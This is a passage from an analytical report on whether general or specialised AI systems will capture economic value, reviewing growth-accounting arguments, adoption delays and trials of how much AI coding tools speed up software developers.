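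Shah and Drexler continued the argument by email. Drexler said that unified agents seem more efficient only because people can't see the machinery inside them. He expected few direct links between skills as different as organic chemistry, ancient Greek and traffic planning, so putting them in one system would gain little. Shah thought that with enough computing power, data and model capacity, a closely integrated system would beat a collection of separate parts at any particular task. To test whether unrelated skills overlap, one reader proposed connecting the inner layers of a network that plays Mario to those of one that translates Greek, then seeing how strong the connections become during training.

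Two years later, Shah argued that at any given time, people handle the most complex tasks by combining separate parts. As computing power and data grow, integrated systems take over those tasks and people move on to harder ones. On this view, specialised tools would still be used for the hardest tasks until AI reached roughly human level, though no particular tool would keep that role for long. Shah didn't claim to know what would happen after that.

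### After language models

Drexler finished his report before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Four years later he wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single technology was now being used to translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He conceded that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a general agent would be more complicated than a set of services. He also thought that general agents might be easier to develop than he had believed.

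He still kept his main conclusion. Developers can adapt a broad model to a particular job with extra training or a page of instructions, so general models also make specialised products easier to create. Matthew Barnett thought the rise of broad models was a more serious problem for the report, which had said little about them.

In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler describes generality as a specialised job. A large model interprets the request, keeps track of the whole project and hands pieces of it to smaller specialists, much as the main contractor for an aircraft orders parts from other firms.

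His economic argument starts with the cost of training. This grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) multiplied by the amount of training data. The best amount of data also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, *N*, so the cost grows with *N*². For the price of training one model with 500 billion parameters, a developer could train

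(500/50)² = 100

models with 50 billion parameters each. Together they would have 5 trillion parameters, ten times as many as the large model, and each would be about ten times cheaper to run.

The comparison overstates the specialists' combined capacity, because each of them needs to understand language and have some common sense. Suppose this shared knowledge takes up 80% of every small model. The hundred models then have 1 trillion parameters for their specialities, plus 40 billion parameters of shared knowledge repeated in each model. Counting the shared knowledge only once gives 1.04 trillion parameters, about twice the capacity of the large model instead of ten times.

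Drexler also explains why AI companies have mostly built bigger general models despite this arithmetic. To create a good specialised model, someone must decide where specialisation is worthwhile, choose the training data and recognise bad results. The people who can make these judgements work in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, and few of them know how to train models. AI companies have therefore found it easier to spend more money on one model that learns everything.

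He expects AI assistants to remove much of this obstacle, for example by guiding cardiologists through the creation of a cardiology model. This may be the most important way faster development could help specialised tools, because the effort of building them has held them back. Assistants would reduce some parts of that effort more than others. They can prepare data and run the training, but the agents that rebuilt scientific software couldn't reliably judge whether their results were correct, so a cardiologist would still have to find the time to check.

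Biomni, a research system from Stanford, combines a general language model with 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. The model decides which of them to use, and the tools do the specialised work.

Tomašev and colleagues, who cite Drexler as a forerunner, think that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them general on its own. In their example, one agent finds market news and company filings, another extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a third writes code to analyse the trends. A coordinating agent divides up the work and writes the final report. They expect buyers to prefer cheap models that are good enough, because the most capable model costs too much for most tasks. They argue that a specialised model might still be slightly cheaper even if the most capable model's price fell sharply.

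A slightly cheaper specialised tool may not win over a business that already uses a general model, because the business might pay a little more to avoid finding, connecting and checking another supplier. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a network of specialised agents will remain sparse if the agents are costly to deploy, and they look to common communication standards to reduce that cost. They also suggest that a better coordinator could turn the network into a general system quite suddenly, without any improvement in the specialists. Much of the profit might then go to the owner of the coordinator, which is the least specialised part of the system.

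## The case that most economic value lies outside software development

Some writers doubt that faster software development will matter a great deal, although people who expect general AI to win and people who expect specialised tools to win both think it will. Most paid work has little to do with software or research, and a new program earns nothing until somebody uses it. On this view, the companies that gain most from AI will be those whose systems do the largest share of ordinary work, and how fast those systems write code will matter little.

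### What research is worth

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this case with figures for the US economy in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They were responding to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all singled out scientific progress as one of AI's greatest benefits. Erdil and Barnett count as R&D only the research and development that companies and governments explicitly pay for, not every new idea someone has at work.

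US labour productivity, the value an average worker produces in an hour, grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The table uses estimates to divide up that growth, and its last row covers the remainder.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
| --- | --- |
| Research paid for by companies | 0.2 |
| Research paid for by government | 0.2 |
| More machines, buildings and other capital per worker | about 0.95 |
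| Everything else, such as better management and learning on the job | about 0.55 |

Research therefore explains about a fifth of the growth. If AI had doubled research's contribution throughout those 34 years and changed nothing else, productivity would have grown by 2.3% a year, and by the end the average worker would have produced about 14% more than they actually did. That gain would have been useful, but it wouldn't have transformed the economy.

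The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Economists measure an input's importance by its elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by 1%. Erdil and Barnett put this at about 0.6 for labour and think it is about a fifth of that, or 0.12, for research. On these figures, doubling the economy's labour would raise output by about 52% (2^0.6 ≈ 1.52), while doubling its research would raise output by about 9%. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs.

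The same figures suggest that research is a good place for the first AI workers. Adding 1% to all labour costs about 20 times as much as adding 1% to research labour, but raises output only about five times as much. If we treat all research spending as pay, a dollar spent on extra research labour would buy roughly four times as much extra output as a dollar spent on extra labour of all kinds. Erdil and Barnett's total can still be right, because there is far more ordinary work to do. They also note that most of the benefit of a company's research goes to other people. An AI company might therefore earn more from bookkeeping than from research, even if society would gain more from the research.

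### Doubts about the accounting

Erdil and Barnett argue that even if the data understate what research does for growth, productivity varies between places and periods for too many other reasons for research to explain most of it. They calculate that even if research caused all the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, its elasticity would be about 0.3, half that of labour.

Research is hard to separate from investment. When an office replaces its typewriters with computers, statisticians record an investment in capital, but nobody could have bought the computers if researchers hadn't invented them. Sytsma explains in his study for RAND that, in standard growth theory, adding capital brings smaller and smaller gains unless technology improves too. By Erdil and Barnett's figures, research accounts for about half of the improvement in technology and methods, so its share of long-run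 growth could be closer to a half than a fifth.

Economic output also leaves out much of what people want from research. A cheap cure for cancer would be worth far more to patients than it would add to output. A government might care more about a lead in chip design, cyberattacks or weapons than about a larger gain spread across shops and offices. Output figures are therefore better evidence of which companies will make money than of who could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Even so, new weapons need factories, and Erdil and Barnett expect AI to speed up research mainly by doing the ordinary work that research depends on, such as building infrastructure.

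AI that improves AI could be an exception to the historical pattern, but they think a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably stop the process early.

### Why research may not come first

The speed of programming would still matter a lot if AI could take over science long before ordinary jobs, but Erdil and Barnett also doubt that it could. They took 14 tasks that medical scientists do, as listed in the occupational survey O*NET, and guessed which ones need only abstract reasoning, including writing and coding. Only six did, and just one of those was among the five most important tasks. Abstract reasoning is enough to write a grant application, but not to prepare a tissue sample or handle toxic materials safely. They then had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work needs either a physical presence or skilled,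 independent use of a computer.

They argue that an AI able to do all of a scientist's job could also do many routine jobs, and would probably have started doing those first.

Their example makes this argument look stronger than it is, because an AI researcher doesn't need to prepare tissue. Critics have given several reasons why AI research might be automated early. AI researchers are very expensive, so even a costly replacement could save money. Few regulations would prevent it, and the companies that build AI already know how the work is done. Unlike a surgeon, a researcher can also try twenty bad ideas to find one good one. Others have replied that research is unusually hard to automate because it involves doing things nobody has done before, often without an established way to tell whether they worked.

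Erdil and Barnett also pointed out that programmers had been automating parts of research for decades, with better software libraries and then with AI assistants, without any explosion of discoveries. This was reasonable evidence in early 2025, but AI assistants then were much weaker than today's coding agents.

Events since then have partly gone against the order Erdil and Barnett expected, with AI reaching AI research before most offices. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were already doing many of the company's research tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, an assessment by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that most American firms were using AI lightly or not at all. But Erdil and Barnett were writing about AI taking over research completely, and people at OpenAI still decide what to investigate.

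### Broad use and broad systems

If Erdil and Barnett are right, writing software quickly gives a company access to only a small part of the money AI could make. But their argument favours AI that can do many kinds of work. They expect a "general automation explosion", and they advise AI companies to focus on agents that can browse the web, operate commercial software and do standard office tasks.

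A tool can be narrow and still be widely used. Almost every large company uses payroll software, for example. A thousand narrow tools could together automate a thousand kinds of work, and the growth figures would look the same. The task lists are a better argument for general AI, because even an ordinary job mixes many skills. A hotel receptionist takes bookings, calms angry guests and notices when the lift sounds wrong, so replacing one with narrow tools is difficult for the same reason that dividing up the bicycle launch is.

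### From invention to everyday use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think software speed is overrated, but they argue from the history of how people adopt technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

They divide the process into four stages. The examples and speed limits below come mainly from Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

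| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Researchers develop new AI methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | A product must work reliably, including in rare cases |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use a product | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and some uses are dangerous |
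| Diffusion | Use spreads and society adjusts | Highly personalised products | Firms must reorganise, and laws and customs must change |

Coding agents mostly help with building software. Suppose a hospital needs six months to build a program that warns of dangerous infections, then 18 months to test it on patients, train staff and change ward routines. If AI makes the building ten times faster, the whole project takes 18.6 months instead of 24, and further improvements in coding speed could save less than three weeks.

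Testing can be slow for good reason. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly been repeating what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes important decisions about people, for example by estimating whether somebody will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old.

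Narayanan compares the last stage to the electrification of factories. Factories that replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, which took decades.

The stages also depend on each other, because developers need to see a product in use before they can fix it. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts the chess program AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better than any human in history after three hours of playing against itself. When the commentary appeared, Waymo had spent about 20 years on development and still wasn't offering rides on freeways or in snow, because its engineers had to test each stage on real roads.

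Narayanan and Kapoor's main figures on use date from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. A newer estimate by The Economist, reported in The Nightly's March 2026 article *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, put the boost to productivity growth over the previous year at 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points. The Economist thought even this was almost certainly too high, because the estimate assumed that workers spend all the time they save productively.

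Two kinds of user can avoid much of the delay. A company that already lets its staff use a general assistant may get a new ability in the next update, so slow adoption could favor general systems over narrow tools, at least where mistakes do little harm. AI companies can also use their own inventions immediately. OpenAI, for example, can have its agents monitor a training run without waiting for customers to adopt them, so slow adoption elsewhere is weak evidence of how fast AI can improve AI.

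### A revised position

In discussing self-improving AI, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that AI produces benefits and harms when people put it to use, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. A hospital's rules, for example, don't loosen because a model has become better at programming, and that would still be true if AI began to improve itself.

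Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the prospect of self-improvement more seriously in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure how close it is to automating AI research. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects society. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed.

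Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They ask whether regulators could make the trials faster too, perhaps by replacing some of them with computer simulations. This possibility weakens the case for a slow transition, because people may be able to shorten the delays it relies on. It also makes the outcome depend on regulators and hospital managers as much as on programmers.

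Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. AI has done very well in mathematics that a computer can check, but much of the world's paid work has no such check.

### Tools and agents in a simulated economy

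Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations each of a "Tool World" and an "Agent World" and compared both with an economy without further help from AI. The results seem to show how much of AI's value people could get from tools alone.

| | Average yearly growth, 2025–2045 | Average output in 2045, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% (median 4.6%) | 3.68 |

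On these averages, tools add only about 1% as much output as agents by 2045. Much of the gap comes from a few simulations with explosive growth. An economy that grew at Agent World's median rate of 4.6% would end up about 1.7 times as large as one without AI, rather than 3.68 times. Even then, tools would add only about 4% as much output as agents.

The equations explain why tools do so badly. In Tool World,

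output = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *H*)^0.65,

where *K* is capital, *A* is the level of technology and *H* is the number of human workers. In Agent World,

output = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*H* + *ωM*))^0.65,

where *M* is the number of AI agents and *ω* is how productive each agent is compared with a person. Sytsma let *ω* range from 1 to 10. If there were as many agents as people and each was only as good as a person, output would immediately be about 57% higher, since 2^0.65 ≈ 1.57.

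AI doesn't appear in the Tool World equation. Tools can only help by improving technology, *A*, and Sytsma assumed that all such improvement comes from research. His tools make each researcher between 1.1 and 1.9 times as productive, but an accountant who finishes a tax return in half the time with an AI tool adds nothing in his model. The model therefore leaves out the use of AI in ordinary work, which Erdil and Barnett consider the most important benefit of AI. We can't use the simulations to judge whether widely used tools would capture most of the gain. The Economist's estimate for a single year may be generous, but it is higher than the 0.2 points a year that Sytsma's tools add.

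Sytsma is much more generous to agents, assuming that they can replace people in any job and that nobody has trouble adjusting. He acknowledges that studies of current AI suggest it works better alongside people than in place of them, and that Agent World would grow much more slowly if this remained true. Tool World came out slightly ahead in about 2% of his simulations, because Agent World had too little computing power and its agents were inefficient.

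The model's equations don't measure how many kinds of task a system can do, so the model compares tools with agents rather than narrow AI with general AI. A million agents that could only process insurance claims would count the same as a million that could do anything. The model also doesn't include rival companies or countries, so it can't show whether anyone would keep a lead.

One result does support the importance of software. The best predictor of Agent World's advantage was the number of agents that a given amount of computing power could run, which Sytsma varied a thousandfold. Better software can raise that number without new chips. If coding agents doubled it, they could add a great deal to output even though programming is a small part of the economy.

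### What AI has added so far

It isn't yet clear that AI has raised productivity much. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Stephen Brown, who concluded that AI was making a large contribution because output in the information and communication industries had risen while employment there had fallen. But those industries include software companies, and they could become much more productive without much change in hospitals or shops.

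Carollo and colleagues find that generative AI's effect on productivity across the whole economy still appears small, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the technology's spread. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that US labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. But a measure that removes the effects of adding capital and of working existing staff and equipment harder grew by only 0.07%.

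Most of the effect that economists can measure comes from building AI rather than using it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. Spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of US output. But about three quarters of that went on imports, which don't count towards US output, so by the third quarter of 2026 the boom had raised output by only about 0.3%. Including the extra spending encouraged by the accompanying rise in share prices brought the figure to about 0.6%.

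Furman warns that this result comes from one model. Official statistics may also miss some of what American chip designers contribute when factories abroad make their chips. Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that this omission, which mostly involves Nvidia, lowers measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points.

Furman left any productivity gains from AI out of his simulation. He thinks they are beginning to appear, but describes the signs as "debatable and not large".

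## How much faster developers work with AI

National statistics are too broad to show how AI affects programmers' work. Researchers can test the first claim in the chain, that AI makes software development much faster, by comparing programmers they allow to use AI with programmers they don't. In such trials, the effect of AI has ranged from cutting the time for a task by more than half to increasing it by a fifth. All of the trials used tools older than today's coding agents, and researchers now struggle to find programmers who will work without AI.

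### The first trials

GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, suggested the next line or function as a programmer typed. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a web server, a program that sends pages to browsers, as quickly as they could. Those with Copilot took about 56% less time than those without it.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) doubt in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that this figure applies to ordinary work. The server was very basic, and the programmers could see the tests their code had to pass. The AI had probably learned from many similar servers, whereas much of a programmer's normal work involves changing code that only a few colleagues have read.

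In field experiments with 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs, Cui and colleagues found that access to an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by an average of 26%. They counted each *pull request*, a proposed change to shared code that others review before merging, as a completed task. Quispe and Xu (2026) point out in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* that developers who had joined their company recently gained more.

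The gap between the 26% and Peng's 56% is larger than it looks, because the 26% is an increase in tasks completed and the 56% is a reduction in time per task. A developer who spends 56% less time on each task could finish about 2.3 times as many in a day. Finishing 26% more requires only about 21% less time per task. Counting pull requests can also mislead, because a developer who splits one change into three will seem to have done more.

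### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues ran METR's trial in the first half of 2025, using real work tasks defined in advance. They recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed bug fixes and new features they wanted to work on anyway, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

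The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and they took 19% longer when they could use AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. Comparing average times alone gives a 34% slowdown, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for this to get the 19% figure.

This result contradicted the forecasts. Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning experts 38%. Even afterwards, the developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

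At a 19% slowdown, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI takes 119 minutes with it. A developer who thought AI had saved 20% of the time must have believed the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it.

The developers' mistake in estimating time was specific to AI. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. In Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Nate Rush, one of the researchers, acknowledges that the study doesn't fully explain the mistake. Some of the developers found that working with AI took less effort, which might have made the time seem shorter.

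Kwa (2026) compared the finished work of ten developers in the trial who did some tasks with AI and some without. Their pull requests added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Measuring productivity by lines written per hour would probably have led to the opposite conclusion, that AI had helped.

### Why AI slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues used screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. With AI, they spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output or doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code.

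The researchers considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help. They also knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and it slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI was often unreliable. It also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. For example, a developer may remember that users complained the last time someone moved a menu, but an AI that has read only the code has no record of those complaints and might move it again.

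The evidence counted against some other explanations, such as cheating, an unfamiliar code editor or outdated AI models. It was less clear whether using AI had led developers to do more than a task required, or whether they would have done better with more practice. With only 16 developers, the researchers couldn't reliably separate the causes.

Random assignment makes the trial good evidence about these developers using these tools, but much weaker evidence about other developers. Becker and colleagues thought AI might greatly speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. A start-up building a new narrow tool is more likely to be working in those conditions than on a million lines of old code.

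The choice of tasks in the trial may have hidden some of AI's benefits. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

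METR thinks both figures probably understate the benefit. More and more developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lost many of the people who expected to gain most from using it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people another reason not to take part. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

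Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five take nine hours each and five take one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 50. If the developer submits only the nine-hour tasks, the trial will measure a time saving of 10% instead of 50%.

Some participants also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

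Agents make it harder to measure how long a task takes, because a developer can work on something else while an agent fixes a bug. Suppose two tasks would each take 45 minutes by hand, and a developer uses agents to finish both in the same hour. AI appears to have made the work take a third longer if the developer records the full hour for each task, but to have cut the time by a third if they record half an hour for each.

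METR proposed several ways around these problems, such as shorter trials with higher pay, or trials in which everyone does the same assigned tasks. It also considered having each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. But developers who refuse to do half of their work without AI are even less likely to agree to do all of it without AI. By early December 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its smaller research updates, included no newer trial of this kind.

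METR (2026) tried to measure time savings without asking anyone to give up AI. It collected 5,305 records of work that seven of its staff had done with Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task, and METR compared this with the time the person actually spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others usually ran only one.

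METR treats these figures as rough upper limits. People choose tasks that suit AI, and the model usually estimated longer times than the staff did for a sample of the work. Some of the work would also never have happened without AI. In a small sample from one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time.

### Agents at Microsoft

Researchers can also study what happens when developers start using AI, rather than asking them to work without it. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where all three work. In early 2026 the company was introducing Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that run commands to carry out instructions engineers type in a text window. Engineers who adopted either tool merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimate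 they would have otherwise, and the increase lasted all four months of the study.

The company's records show who used the agents and when, so the researchers didn't have to rely on anyone's memory. The study could also include enthusiasts who would have refused to join METR's trial. But Microsoft didn't assign the agents at random. In the Copilot CLI part of the study, engineers were more likely to try the tool if they had been merging more code beforehand or if their colleagues used it. If people tended to start using an agent just as they entered a busy period, they would have done some of the extra work anyway. Microsoft also owns GitHub, which sells Copilot, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

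Microsoft's engineers had been able to use Copilot in their code editors for several years, so the 24% measures what the newer agents added to older AI tools, not the gain over programming by hand.

In open-source projects, the gain from coding agents depended heavily on whether people already used AI tools. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared projects that adopted agents, mostly in mid-2025, with similar projects that hadn't. The number of saved changes to the code rose by about 36% in projects with no sign of earlier AI tools, but by only 3% in projects where people already used code editors with AI. The 3% rise could easily have been chance.

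The projects with earlier AI tools were also more popular and active, which may have made them slower to accept changes. Microsoft's engineers gained 24% even though they already had AI, perhaps because agents had improved by 2026. The Microsoft study also measured individual developers, while the other measured whole projects, and a developer can work faster without the project speeding up.

### Work in unfamiliar languages

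Timing a task can't show whether AI lets people do work they would otherwise have avoided. Programmers often specialise in a few languages, and an expert in one may find it slow and difficult to write good software in another. An AI agent can write most of the unfamiliar code while the programmer explains what it should do and checks that it works.

Quispe and Xu looked for this effect among 5,346 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They dated each developer's adoption of Claude Code from the first saved change that listed Claude as a co-author. In the month of adoption, the number of languages a developer used rose by 2.5 from an average of 0.9. The average was below one because some developers wrote no code in some months. Developers also started using an average of 1.2 more languages that were new to them, roughly four times the usual increase.

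Developers who had worked in few languages started working in two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with broader experience. About two thirds of the rise in the number of languages remained when Quispe and Xu excluded every change that listed Claude as a co-author.

This doesn't prove that Claude Code caused the expansion. Someone who had already decided to write an app in an unfamiliar language may have installed Claude Code to help, and would have used the language without it. Quispe and Xu therefore treat their result as an association. They claim only that developers could produce software in the new languages with an agent's help, not that the developers learned them.

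If agents have this effect, a small company could build a product without hiring a specialist for every language it uses. That would help the makers of narrow tools at least as much as the large AI companies, which can already afford specialists.

### Working faster but understanding less

Saving time on one task can leave a developer less prepared for the next. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variation on noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

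The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about how their own code worked. Everyone then had to add features to their game using only the limited chatbot. The students who had used the agent did not do much better at this, even though they started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent tended to do worse.

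The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is far weaker than current models, and developers at work can usually keep using their agent on the next task. The students' lack of understanding would matter less if the agent could reliably make the later changes too, but it would still matter when a person had to judge whether those changes were right.

### Speed and value

How much faster AI makes someone also depends on which tasks are counted. In a note on measuring productivity, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests, which take five hours each. AI cuts a pull request to one hour but doesn't speed up the documents.

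Before AI, the engineer produced four documents and 0.8 pull requests a day. With AI, the same work takes 4.8 hours instead of eight, so the engineer is 1.67 times as fast at the old mix of tasks. But in a full day the engineer now produces four documents and four pull requests, which would have taken 24 hours without AI. By that measure, the engineer is three times as fast.

Neither figure is the increase in the value of the engineer's work. If we follow METR in measuring value by the square root of the number of documents multiplied by the number of pull requests, a day's work is worth

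√(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) ≈ 2.24

times as much as before. The figure for the old tasks is too low because it ignores the benefit of doing more of what has become cheap. The figure for the new tasks is too high because the engineer would never have spent 20 hours on those pull requests without AI. METR uses the name "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it cheap. Kwa gives the example of redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

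People's own reports show a similar gap. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers. By their median estimates, AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question about value.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in its first trial had been, reported the smallest increases in value. METR also examined seven people whose answers implied that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could find the resulting work for only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff estimated in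 informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster, but that METR considered this very weak evidence.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found that results were positive more often when researchers asked developers for their impressions than when they measured outcomes objectively or tested the results statistically. This is consistent with METR's first trial, though developers' impressions can also include real benefits that timing misses, such as feeling less tired after a task that took just as long.

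The same review found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used only about five. One study might measure the time taken to finish a task, another the number of changes to the code, and a third developers' satisfaction. A reported 20% improvement in productivity from AI would mean something different in each study.

### Why no single figure holds for late 2026

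The main results are easier to compare if we convert them to work finished per hour, with 1.00 meaning no change. The conversion assumes that tasks stay the same size and people work the same number of hours. The ranges in brackets come from the confidence intervals.

| Study | Compared with | Work finished per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web server exercise | No AI | 2.27 |
| Field experiments with early assistants | No assistant | 1.26 |
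| METR trial, early 2025 | No AI | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) |
| METR trial, late 2025, returning developers | No AI | 1.22 (0.92–1.61) |
| METR trial, late 2025, new developers | No AI | 1.04 (0.92–1.18) |
| Microsoft, early 2026 | Earlier AI tools | 1.24 |

Averaging these numbers would not be useful. The Microsoft figure excludes whatever the engineers had already gained from older AI tools. METR's second trial is missing many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and the web server exercise measures one short job that suited AI unusually well.

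None of the studies in the table tested the agents of late 2026. The Microsoft study ended in April, and agents have improved a great deal since. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October. By the time researchers have recruited developers, run a trial and published the results, many developers are using better agents than the ones tested.

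The effect also varies widely between workplaces. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) cites a McKinsey study from August 2026 in which 25% of organisations reported at least doubling their productivity and 30% reported a decrease.

Current agents probably make most developers who use them faster. The gain is probably largest for people starting new projects or working in code they don't know, and smallest for experts maintaining large systems they know well. The evidence doesn't show that the typical developer has become several times faster, but the best trials would have missed many of the people and tasks for which gains that large might occur.

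Comparing AI-assisted work with work by hand may not make sense for the most ambitious projects. The engineer who asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system, for example, would probably never have started such a project alone.

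## Whether faster coding becomes more finished software

Customers benefit from new code only after somebody has checked it, combined it with the rest of the product and released it. *Pass-through* is the share of a gain in coding speed that shows up as more finished software. If a company's developers write 50% more code and the company releases 10% more software, pass-through is 20%. Two large studies from 2026 followed code from the developer towards the customer, and in both, most of the gain disappeared before the software was finished.

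### A feature that takes 100 hours

In a hypothetical project, a company needs 100 hours to add a feature to its product. Writing the code takes 30 hours and review by colleagues takes 20. The other 50 go to work such as finding out what customers want, agreeing on a design and releasing the result. The split varies widely between real projects.

If AI makes coding ten times faster, the 30 hours of coding become three and the total falls to 73. The company finishes the feature about 1.37 times as fast (100/73). Even instant coding would only cut the total to 70 hours, a speedup of 1.43. Amdahl's law applies here too, because review and planning limit the speedup just as the manager's price approval did in the earlier example.

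Faster coding can also slow down the later steps. In one of the two studies, review took 49% longer. With that increase, review would take about 30 hours instead of 20, bringing the total to about 83 hours and the speedup to 1.21. The slower review would cancel more than a third of the 27 hours that AI saved.

Faster coding can increase the output of finished software even less if different people do each step. A developer who finishes early can start on another feature, but that feature also needs a reviewer. If the reviewers were already busy full-time, the company would finish no more features until it hired more reviewers or moved developers into review.

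### From lines of code to releases

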